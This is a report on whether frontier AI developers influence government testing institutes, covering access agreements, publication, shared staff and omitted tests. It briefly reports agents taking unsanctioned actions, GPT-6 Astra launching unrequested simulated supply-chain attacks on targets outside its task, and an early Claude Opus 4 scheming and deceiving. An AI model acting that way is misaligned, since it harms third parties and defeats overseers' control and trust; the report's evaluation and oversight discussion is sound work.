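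Technical help is harder to notice. The right prompt or setting can change a score by several points, as CAISI found when it used Z.ai's published prompt for mathematics. Tests of safeguards need more help. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving the British and American testers early versions of its safeguards, unprotected models and the scores its filters assigned to each request. Testers can use those scores to tell whether a new attack is getting closer to working. But testers who learn about a system mainly from its maker may look for weaknesses mostly where the maker expects them.

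Finally, the evaluator may need permission to publish. The non-profit METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. So at least one leading developer has asked for a right of approval and received it, though METR is not a government body and the condition is not evidence that OpenAI removed anything.

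A right to block publication could mislead the public even if every published sentence were true. If three of ten evaluations find a serious problem and developers block two of those three, the public sees eight reports, only one of which describes a serious problem. The rate then appears to be about 13% when it is 30%.

### What the agreements provide

The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to "major new models" before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks, which gave the two companies a formal part in developing the methods. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies' models.

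Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own deals to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms of the new round:

- CAISI can test models before release and study them afterwards.
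- Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.
- The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

NIST adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't.

Neither announcement explains who chooses the tests, what the office must keep confidential, or whether a company can review a report before it comes out. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the second announcement within a week. The White House ordered the removal, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

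Britain published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. These are broad statements of intent, mostly about using AI in public services and the economy. They are not testing contracts, and they leave the same questions about publication unanswered.

Some companies also contribute money or computing. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as intended. Its first backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which supplied cloud computing. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million in February 2026. That is less than a tenth of the institute's annual funding, and it pays for grants, not for tests of OpenAI's models. The money could still affect which problems academics work on, and therefore which tests they can later offer the institute.

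The American centre gets help in kind from Scale AI, which built the DualChem chemistry benchmark under a research partnership with the centre that dates from February 2025. FedScoop reports that the benchmark has 600 questions and that Scale has run about 30 frontier models on it. The best scored about 67%, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use. That finding is awkward for developers, although one of them, Meta, has owned nearly half of Scale since June 2025. Meta's stake can't explain why the centre chose Scale, because the partnership came first, but it is a reason to check how Meta's models do on the test.

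### What has CAISI published?

In May 2026 NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Only a few of these are public. The table lists the seven known reports on particular models by CAISI and its predecessor, including two that came after that announcement.

| Model | Report published | Developer's country | Announced testing agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
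| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (with UK AISI) | November 2024 | United States | Yes |
| o1 (with UK AISI) | December 2024 | United States | Yes |
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | China | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | China | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | China | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | China | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | China | No |

Five of the seven reports cover Chinese models without an agreement, and two cover American models with one. At most five of the seven can belong to the "more than 40", so at least 35 evaluations had no public report of their own. NIST doesn't explain how it counts evaluations, but even if each DeepSeek model counts separately, at least 33 had no report of their own.

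The pattern suggests that developers with agreements can keep their results private, but nationality could also explain it, because every developer with an agreement is American and every one without is Chinese. The Action Plan had steered CAISI towards Chinese models, and an administration that wants American AI to dominate has its own reasons not to publicise flaws in American products.

The dates fit the second explanation better. The August 2024 agreements were already in force when the institute published its reports on Claude and o1, so having an agreement did not by itself prevent publication. The reports on individual American models stopped after the change of administration. The renegotiated agreements may also have tightened the rules on publication, but outsiders cannot check this without the text.

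Nvidia is an American company that releases open-weight models and is not among the five companies with announced agreements. CAISI could download one of its models and publish an assessment within weeks, as it does with Chinese models. If it did, its silence about OpenAI and Google would look more like a result of their agreements, but nationality would be the better explanation if it only ever published on Chinese models.

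CAISI has included American models in its reports only for comparison. The reports show, for example, that GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 on a hacking test, but not whether GPT-5.5's safeguards were good enough before OpenAI released it.

### Who stopped the reports?

Hindustan Times reports that in June 2026 government officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the president's order on classified testing. CAISI continued to test models internally. OpenAI had meanwhile talked with officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

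This is good evidence that developers had not arranged the halt, but it is less clear that OpenAI wanted more publication. The likely alternative to CAISI was a process run by security officials, who might delay a launch. A company facing that alternative would have good reason to prefer a small office it already knew, even one that sometimes published unwelcome results.

The two July reports, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and the joint report on Kimi K3, came out despite the halt. Either officials had made an exception for Chinese models or the halt had lapsed. The Associated Press reported that the centre had gone quiet again by November, and that some critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

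The centre still publishes guidance on how others should run tests, while the public sees little of what its own tests find. On 24 November it requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The government also has more power over these companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter from five senators complaining of a "black-box" process for limiting access to models. They cited the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and noted that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. In March 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, yet Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement. A company with that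 much to lose has good reason to give CAISI what it asks for, so American developers may be less free to refuse than the lack of a legal duty implies.

### When Britain published bad news

The British government has less power over American companies, so developers' influence should be easier to find at UK AISI. Its early practice protected them. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colour, so readers could learn that "Purple" had complied with harmful requests but not which company had made it.

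By 2026 the institute was naming models, and some of its findings were unflattering. In August it reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 test runs. In September it published results on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked the model to do this, and the targets were outside its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

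These findings are much stronger evidence of independence than a high score on a hacking test. A developer can present hacking ability as a sign of a powerful product, and may welcome a government's confirmation of it. An agent that attacks the wrong target without being told to is much harder to market. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also made OpenAI's newest model look less well behaved than its predecessor. If OpenAI had a veto over the institute's findings, it did not use it here, despite having good reason to dislike the result.

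OpenAI may still have had some influence over the timing. It began to release the model on 3 September, and the institute published the Astra results on 28 September, so the first customers had the model for more than three weeks before they could read the results. The gap could be innocent, since analysis takes time and a flaw is safer to describe once the developer has fixed it. But a warning published after the launch is less useful to a customer deciding whether to adopt the model.

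Readers also can't tell from published findings what the institute agreed not to publish. If a developer accepted ten embarrassing results and blocked an eleventh, readers would see only the ten. The British record rules out a general veto for developers, but they might still block a result occasionally.

Companies probably put up with this because UK AISI finds flaws that they would rather fix than read about after an attack. Transformer describes it as routinely finding flaws that other government agencies overlook. A company that withdrew after a bad result would also have to explain why. The institute therefore has some bargaining power, which probably grows with the quality of its work. CAISI is much smaller and has less bargaining power.

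### Is cooperation worth the conditions?

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that, without them, neither institute could test a closed model before its release. The institutes could test only the public version, with its safeguards on, after any dangerous abilities were already available to customers.

Cooperation has also improved products. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The fixes did not depend on publication, so a government that mainly wants flaws repaired might reasonably accept considerable secrecy in return for early access.

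The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, disagreed in *Safety first?* (2024). It argued that voluntary access leaves companies in control of what evaluators see, and that the British government's institute needs legal powers to obtain access, backed by the ability to keep unsafe products off the market. Some of its evidence is out of date, because companies now share unreleased models far more often than they did in early 2024. But the objection about control still holds, because the US government cut off British testers in 2026 and the government's institute could do nothing about it.

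Kalkar and colleagues develop the same objection in their November 2026 paper, which is mainly about independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. They argue that frontier developers hold the data and the models, and so largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. All four researchers belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger role for outside evaluators. The problem they describe is real, but it applies most strongly to private evaluators that a company hires. Governments fund UK AISI and CAISI, which removes one of the developers' main sources of influence.

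Several of their proposals would also suit a government office. Before testing begins, an evaluator would write down its question, its methods and the access it needs, and it would record any later changes. A developer that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral authority would decide. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing by withholding information.

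The written plan looks the most useful, because it would help even without a new law. Suppose UK AISI recorded that it had asked for six weeks and a model without safeguards, but had received eight days and the public version. Publishing this would show readers how the developer had limited the test, without revealing dangerous information or trade secrets. Developers might also grant more time and access if they knew their refusals would be public.

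A technical fix could ease some disputes over access. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods let an evaluator run private questions on a private model without either side seeing the other's material, developers would lose one of their better reasons for refusing access.

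A legal right to demand records would not guarantee that an AI testing office could get or use them. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time, and later audits suffered. An AI testing office could have the same trouble if a developer had never kept the records, or if only the developer's own engineers could understand them.

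### Who would pick the tests under the new pledges?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, which goes well beyond handing over a model for a few weeks. These evaluators might see early versions of a model, failed experiments and the developer's private test results. They could then choose much better tests, because someone who has seen a model misbehave during training knows what to look for.

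The evaluator might still not be free to choose its own tests. The companies made these pledges themselves and are picking their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, and that disputes over publishing findings had already begun. No government office is known to have a right to select the evaluators or their tests. An embedded evaluator could therefore have far better access than UK AISI but less freedom to report what it finds. Anyone judging the arrangement would want to know whether the evaluator may run a test that the company has not approved, and publish the result if the company objects.

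The White House accord of 29 September leaves similar doubts. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Forbes reported that the commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor normally agrees the scope of its work with the client that pays it, so a company could have a large say in the tests unless someone else sets them. The president called the accord "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press found in November that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

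State law may give outsiders more authority. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers, from 2028, to undergo a yearly independent audit for catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, though the law doesn't name an authority to designate them. California's law of September 2026 creates an official status for verification organisations but doesn't require developers to use one. In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license the organisations that test frontier models.

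Developers are also trying to influence what happens after a test. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a loss of control. The risk would have to be one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator under that law could choose any test and publish every result, but if it found that a model could carry out a cyber attack that would cost hospitals $400 million and kill nobody, the government would still have no grounds to act.

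## Do shared staff and advisers carry developers' ideas into government?

A developer can influence the choice of a test without negotiating over it if the official who chooses it learned the job at that developer. Several senior people at the British and American institutes used to work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and others have moved from government to those companies.

### Who moved, and in which direction

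The table lists people who have both influenced government testing and worked for or advised a leading developer.

| Person | Government role | Developer role | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer of UK AISI, and the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025 | Led OpenAI's governance team | Developer |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director of UK AISI from February 2024, later chief scientist | Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Developer |
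| Chris Summerfield | Research director of UK AISI | Google DeepMind, alongside a post at Oxford | Developer |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US institute from April 2024 | OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Developer, then government, then developer |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute, February 2024 to February 2025 | Anthropic from 2025 | Government |
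| Collin Burns | Director of CAISI for about four days in April 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Developer |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser in 2025, and a main drafter of the AI Action Plan | OpenAI by July 2026 | Government |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister who set up UK AISI in 2023 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft from October 2025 | Government |

At Britain's AI Security Institute, former company staff have mostly led the research, while people from government have run the organisation. In March 2025, the institute's *AISI Team* page listed Leung, Irving and Summerfield in technical posts and Ilott, a civil servant, as director. His temporary successor, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute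 adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as a long-term government adviser who helped establish the institute and had also founded a technology company. If former company staff brought their employers' ideas with them, those ideas are more likely to appear in the institute's methods than in its list of risks, which directors and ministers also influence.

A person's last employer is also a poor guide to where their ideas came from. BusinessCloud reports that Leung co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and worked there from 2017 to 2020, before joining OpenAI. She was a main contributor to the July 2023 paper that defined "frontier AI", but she seems to have joined the British government only after it had put the word "Frontier" in its taskforce's name. The term is therefore more likely to have reached government through the paper or the companies' trade body than through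 her change of job.

Christiano has come closest to returning to the developer he left. At OpenAI he helped invent a standard way of training chatbots from people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the non-profit whose testing team became METR, joined the US institute, and now sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI and on its safety committee. It would be hard to tell which of his ideas came from OpenAI and which he brought there.

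Moves from government to developers raise the worry that officials go easy on a future employer. Ball's case shows how hard that is to judge. In July 2026 he predicted that the administration would end up creating regulatory risk for users of Chinese models. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, questioned whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture to benefit OpenAI. Ball replied that he was not proposing such a policy. He had joined the White House from a think tank a year before the exchange, so OpenAI was not paying him when he worked on the plan that directed CAISI to study Chinese models. He might have hoped for a job there, but critics could say that of almost anyone in the field.

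### What the conflict rules cover

US law bars federal officials from working on a matter that would affect their own financial interests, including shares. Small holdings in listed companies are usually exempt, but holdings in private companies are not, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when these people joined the government. A recruit with Anthropic shares would therefore have to sell them, avoid work on Anthropic's models or get a waiver. In 2025 the White House gave Sacks, a venture capitalist, a waiver for his AI work.

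A separate ethics rule normally bars officials for one year from working on matters that involve a former employer. Former officials may not represent a company to the government on a specific matter they handled, but they can still work for that company.

British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and senior ones need approval for new jobs they take within two years of leaving. The government can attach conditions to that approval, such as a ban on lobbying. Ian Hogarth, the investor who became chair of the original taskforce in June 2023, had put money into Anthropic. As a condition of the job, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

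All these rules deal with money or particular companies, so they do little to keep staff from bringing developers' ideas into government. Suppose a former Anthropic researcher at CAISI chooses a hacking test much like one they used at Anthropic, and CAISI runs it on every company's models. The one-year rule probably would not apply, because no particular company is a party to the choice.

### Collin Burns's four days

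The Commerce Department picked Burns to run CAISI in April 2026, and he was out about four days later. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The department's milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), is that it chose somebody else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". The Associated Press later wrote that the centre had hired and fired him within days.

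Only the Post gives a reason, which is plausible because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before. If the Post is right, the case is good evidence of political control, because a company that controlled the centre would be very unlikely to lose a former employee as its director in four days.

But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts describes that as a problem. The objection seems to have been to one company that was out of favour rather than to hiring from developers in general. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have applied equally to both employers, and would have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models for a time without removing him from the job. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much influence other developers have.

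His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent most of his career in government science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists posts at the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Energy, and three years at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Fall knew how to manage a government laboratory, while his predecessor had done research at two frontier developers. Fall resigned in July, and a department official said his appointment had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

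The centre's management included industry experience even under political control. In October Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, is a former executive at Scale AI, which built the DualChem benchmark with the centre. That partnership began about a month before the Senate confirmed him, so he could not have approved it in his present post, but he presumably knows Scale's testing methods better than most officials do.

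### Who else builds the tests

Many test designers work for neither a government nor a developer, but nearly all of the best-known outside groups have also worked with developers.

| Group | Main sources of money | Work with developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Grants at first | Has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic |
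| Redwood Research | Grants | Has done joint research with Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Grants | Has run biology tests for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Irregular | Investors and clients | Has run security tests for OpenAI and Anthropic |

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Not taking payment removes the most obvious pressure, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill to see unreleased models.

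Apollo's record suggests that such a relationship does not always lead evaluators to soften their findings. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in its system card. This single case cannot show how often evaluators do soften their findings.

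Apollo, Redwood and SecureBio have all received grants from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. His investment gives Anthropic no say in the grants, but it means that a charity-funded group's tests may not be wholly separate from the companies.

A contractor can make two clients' tests similar even if the clients never speak to each other. The security company Irregular says in *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* that it advises clients to start with the attacks that worry them and then work out which abilities each attack would require. One example is a talented programmer who uses language models to write ransomware and sells it to criminals. A government and a developer that both followed this advice could easily end up testing the same skills.

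Universities have similar ties. Zico Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety committee. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company that ran a public contest in 2025 to attack AI agents. UK AISI and several developers sponsored the contest.

The US institute's consortium is the broadest of these groups. It started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with universities, banks and campaign groups. Frontier developers were a small minority, though they had more experience with frontier models than most other members. The consortium is less likely than the smaller groups to have brought a particular test into government, because CAISI does not credit it with any of the main benchmarks in its reports on Chinese models.

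### Expertise or a shared outlook?

The case for hiring from developers starts with the risk that inexperienced staff will underestimate what a model can do. Scores depend partly on prompts and tools, so an office whose staff had never worked with frontier models might measure a success rate of 20% on a hacking test when a skilled attacker could get 60% from the same model. The office would then report that the model was safer than it was, which is the mistake a government most wants to avoid.

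Before 2023 only a few companies had such models, so most people with the right experience had worked at or tested models for one of them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies have a conflict of interest, but the private sector has much of the expertise and data.

The field is so small that one paper's 15 authors include an engineer who worked on SWE-bench Verified and on dangerous-capability tests at OpenAI, a UK AISI researcher, a policy adviser at Apollo, the head of SecureBio's AI team and someone who had served as a vice chair for the EU's code of practice.

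Burns is an example of why governments and companies end up with the same people. As a student, before any frontier developer employed him, he co-wrote MMLU, the 2020 knowledge test that CAISI later used in two adapted versions. If companies recruit the academics who build the best tests, and governments then recruit those academics from the companies, government and company tests will look alike even if the companies contributed no ideas.

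Critics who warn of cultural capture accept that these people are skilled, but object to the outlook they bring. A former developer may think a risk is serious because everyone at their old company discussed it, and may never think to ask a benefits claimant or a trade union what else to test. Such a person would be sincere, and no conflict-of-interest rule would detect the influence.

People who leave AI developers for government may be less attached to the industry's outlook than those who stay. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he joined because coordination is important and lacks resources. A critic of companies racing one another would say roughly the same, although this view is also common among safety researchers inside the companies.

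UK AISI's record gives some evidence against simple favouritism. It published the unflattering results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra although a former OpenAI manager had helped build its technical team. It also took up research on persuasion just after OpenAI dropped the subject from its tracked risks. But cultural capture doesn't require favouritism, since someone could judge a former employer's model harshly and still hold that employer's view of which dangers matter.

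A blind comparison would separate the two explanations better. An institute could ask its staff to rate 20 proposed tests, ten of them from developers, and tell only half the staff who made each one. If staff rated the developers' tests highly only when they knew who made them, the developers' status would explain the ratings. If staff who didn't know rated those tests just as highly, the tests might simply be better.

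Even with that result, staff who shared the developers' assumptions might have preferred the developers' tests without seeing the developers' names. The institute could therefore repeat the exercise with equally skilled people from intelligence agencies, hospitals and security firms that have no AI clients. If they chose much the same tests, expertise would be the better explanation. The institute's internal minutes might also show who first proposed each test.

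### Who should develop which tests?

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a way to divide the work without banning anyone with ties to a developer. They compare four approaches in their proposal, which was led from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

| Approach | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute develops the test itself | Independence, security and access to classified information | High cost, and no help to outside groups |
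| The institute works with contractors | Specialist skills, with fairly easy oversight | High cost and the effort of coordination |
| Governments, foundations or companies fund outside groups | Room for experiments and for repeating each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| An AI company develops the test | Expertise at low cost | A conflict of interest and less oversight |

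The choice between them depends on the risk and on the method of testing. The paper announces nine criteria but numbers only eight:

- how rare the necessary knowledge of the risk is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently somebody needs the test
- how far the developer of the test has an incentive to prevent the harm
- how much access to the model the work requires
- how much the test costs to develop
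- what technical skills the method requires
- how easily others can verify that the test works.

The worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is, which may be the missing ninth.

Officials applying the criteria would first ask who is capable of developing the test, and then which of those candidates is most suitable, considering speed and independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, officials would also ask whether a public body could detect a faulty test and how long that would take.

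One of the paper's cases is a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon using public information. An uplift study is a suitable method. Many groups could develop one, because it requires biologists but no classified information, and it does not require deep access to the model unless the developer plans to release the weights. Since the possible harm is very large, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to develop some tests that others can verify.

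They assume that such a study would be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical process, which may be true of designing one but not of running one. The cost of running it strengthens their case for public funding, because a non-profit without public money might have to ask a developer to pay.

Under these criteria, however, the paper assigns tests concerning detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons to government bodies, because the work could need classified information and very close access to the model. It recommends outside groups for some tests of hacking ability, because much of the necessary information is not secret. In 2026, the US government instead gave its classified hacking benchmark to three agencies rather than to outside groups.

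The sorting works only if officials can judge independence fairly, and some of them come from the same small field as the candidates. It would help more with this problem if, as the paper also suggests, a government institute negotiated access to models for outside groups, so that they depended less on contracts with developers, and inspected any contracts they did sign. But UK AISI and CAISI could only ask developers for that access, as they do for their own tests.

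## What do the tests leave out, and are developers the reason?

An institute could run all its tests fairly and still miss a harm that nobody there thought to test for. Critics of the official tests complain mostly about five omissions:

- discrimination, as when a chatbot recommends different neighbourhoods to similar homebuyers because of their race
- reliability in ordinary use, such as whether an agent that books the right flight today will do so tomorrow
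- effects on work, including lost jobs and lower pay
- harms from products already on sale
- whole systems, meaning a model together with its filters, tools and instructions.

The omissions are partial. Singapore's institute tests whole applications, for example, and UK AISI tests the safeguards around a model. Developers might welcome some of these gaps, but an institute could also skip a subject because another regulator handles it, ministers don't want it tested, or nobody knows how to measure it.

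### What civil rights groups asked for

In March 2026, 18 civil rights and campaign groups wrote to NIST about AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmarks. Their requests are in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had already tried the draft's advice by having several language models recommend homes to buyers and checking for racial steering, which means directing people towards or away from a neighbourhood because of their race.

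It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. An evaluator who doesn't think to test for steering can follow every later step correctly and still miss it. The letter gives no figures for how much bias the Alliance found, so it is better evidence about the guide than about the models.

The groups wanted NIST to recommend tests for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a model gives different answers when only a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic changes. Disparate impact means a rule that applies to everyone harms one group more than others. For example, a model that ranks tenants by how long they have lived in the country would disadvantage immigrants even without using nationality as a factor.

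They also asked for new benchmarks in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice, and for monitoring after release. Some of their advice came from practical problems. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented facts and broken prompts that automatic scoring had missed. The Alliance warned that a test which uses one AI model to mark another stops working if a company withdraws the marking model.

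The groups thought existing benchmarks miss discrimination because "the field" has not yet turned human rights concerns into things an evaluator can score. They did not accuse developers of keeping discrimination out of the tests.

### Why a fairness test might not measure fairness

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about fair housing, such as whether a landlord may reject a tenant because of her ancestry. The model answers 95 correctly, and the evaluator reports that it is very fair. But the questions only measure whether the model knows the rules, which a prejudiced estate agent could also know. The test has poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the quality the evaluator reports.

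A better test would use 200 pairs of homebuyers who are identical except for one detail that suggests their race. Suppose the model recommends different neighbourhoods in 40 pairs, but also changes its recommendation for 36 of 200 buyers when the evaluator enters the same details twice. The differences between the pairs may then be due to inconsistency rather than discrimination.

The evaluator then checks the direction of the differences. The model sent the Black buyer to the poorer neighbourhood in 30 of the 40 pairs, and the white buyer in the other ten. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so it is good evidence of steering, which neither the quiz nor the simple count could show.

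*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that problems with construct validity are common. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Almost all had a weakness in at least one area, and only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. The review recommends that researchers define what they want to measure, measure its parts separately and choose representative tasks. The housing quiz would not meet the first recommendation, because its author never decided whether "fair" meant knowing the rules or following them.

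In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued an official guide that gave evaluators several of the review's instructions in nearly the same words. UK AISI researchers had helped write the review, so this advice probably reached the guide through academics and government staff. The review is a good example of a shared academic source. Its advice makes it harder to misrepresent what a test measures, which does not obviously help developers.

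However, the network did not apply the advice to discrimination. Its one hiring example concerns whether a tool finds suitable candidates, not whether it treats groups equally. The guide also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would rule out most tests for steering.

### When a safety score mostly measures capability

Some benchmarks with "safety" in their description may largely measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, an analysis led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, using the scale that captured most of the differences between the models' results on ordinary capability tests. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark.

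More capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. For ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation between capability and score was about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The paper's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create ETHICS, so the team was also criticising his own work. Correlations were weak or negative for tests of social bias. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they knew more that could help an attacker.

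A developer could therefore make a bigger model and present its higher score on ETHICS as progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They recommend that researchers report how closely scores on a safety benchmark track capability, and concentrate on benchmarks whose scores do not.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, whatever the reason. The finding is also a smaller problem for UK AISI and CAISI than for companies, because a high score on their main tests means that a model is more dangerous. It matters more for the choice of subjects, because UK AISI dropped bias, and bias tests measured something that general progress did not improve.

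Later results support the view that some kinds of safety don't improve automatically. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than its less capable predecessor. Researchers at Princeton have found a similar problem with reliability.

### Can users rely on an agent that usually succeeds?

Accuracy is the share of tasks an agent gets right, but two agents with the same accuracy can be different to work with. Suppose both average seven out of ten office tasks. One always completes the same seven, so its owner can give the other three to a person. The other has a 70% chance of completing each task, so its owner can't predict which will fail. The chance that it completes a particular task five times in a row is about 17%.

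Most benchmarks report only the 70%. In their comment on AI 800-2, Princeton University researchers proposed 12 measures of reliability in four groups, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults
- predictability, or whether it knows when it is likely to fail
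- safety, or how much damage its failures do.

They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. The agents often coped well with faults such as an interrupted connection, but a harmless change of wording could make them fail. Most also could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. Between early 2024 and late 2025 accuracy rose steadily, while a combined score for the first three groups improved only slightly.

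The researchers call these findings preliminary, partly because they used few benchmarks. They also found wrong answer keys in one benchmark, a test of customer service agents, which made agents that were right and confident look overconfident. When they removed the known errors, predictability scores rose for almost every agent, so part of the apparent unreliability came from the test.

Showing that an agent is highly reliable takes many attempts. In its response to a separate NIST consultation on agent security, Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to a summary by Technology Policy Institute (2026). To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For 99.999%, it would need about 300,000. An institute that has only a few days with an unreleased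 model can't run that many attempts at long tasks.

Security institutes also have a reason to care less about reliability. A hacker can try again after a failure, so a model that breaks into a network in three attempts out of ten is dangerous. With ten attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A hospital would find the same failure rate unacceptable in a model used for prescriptions.

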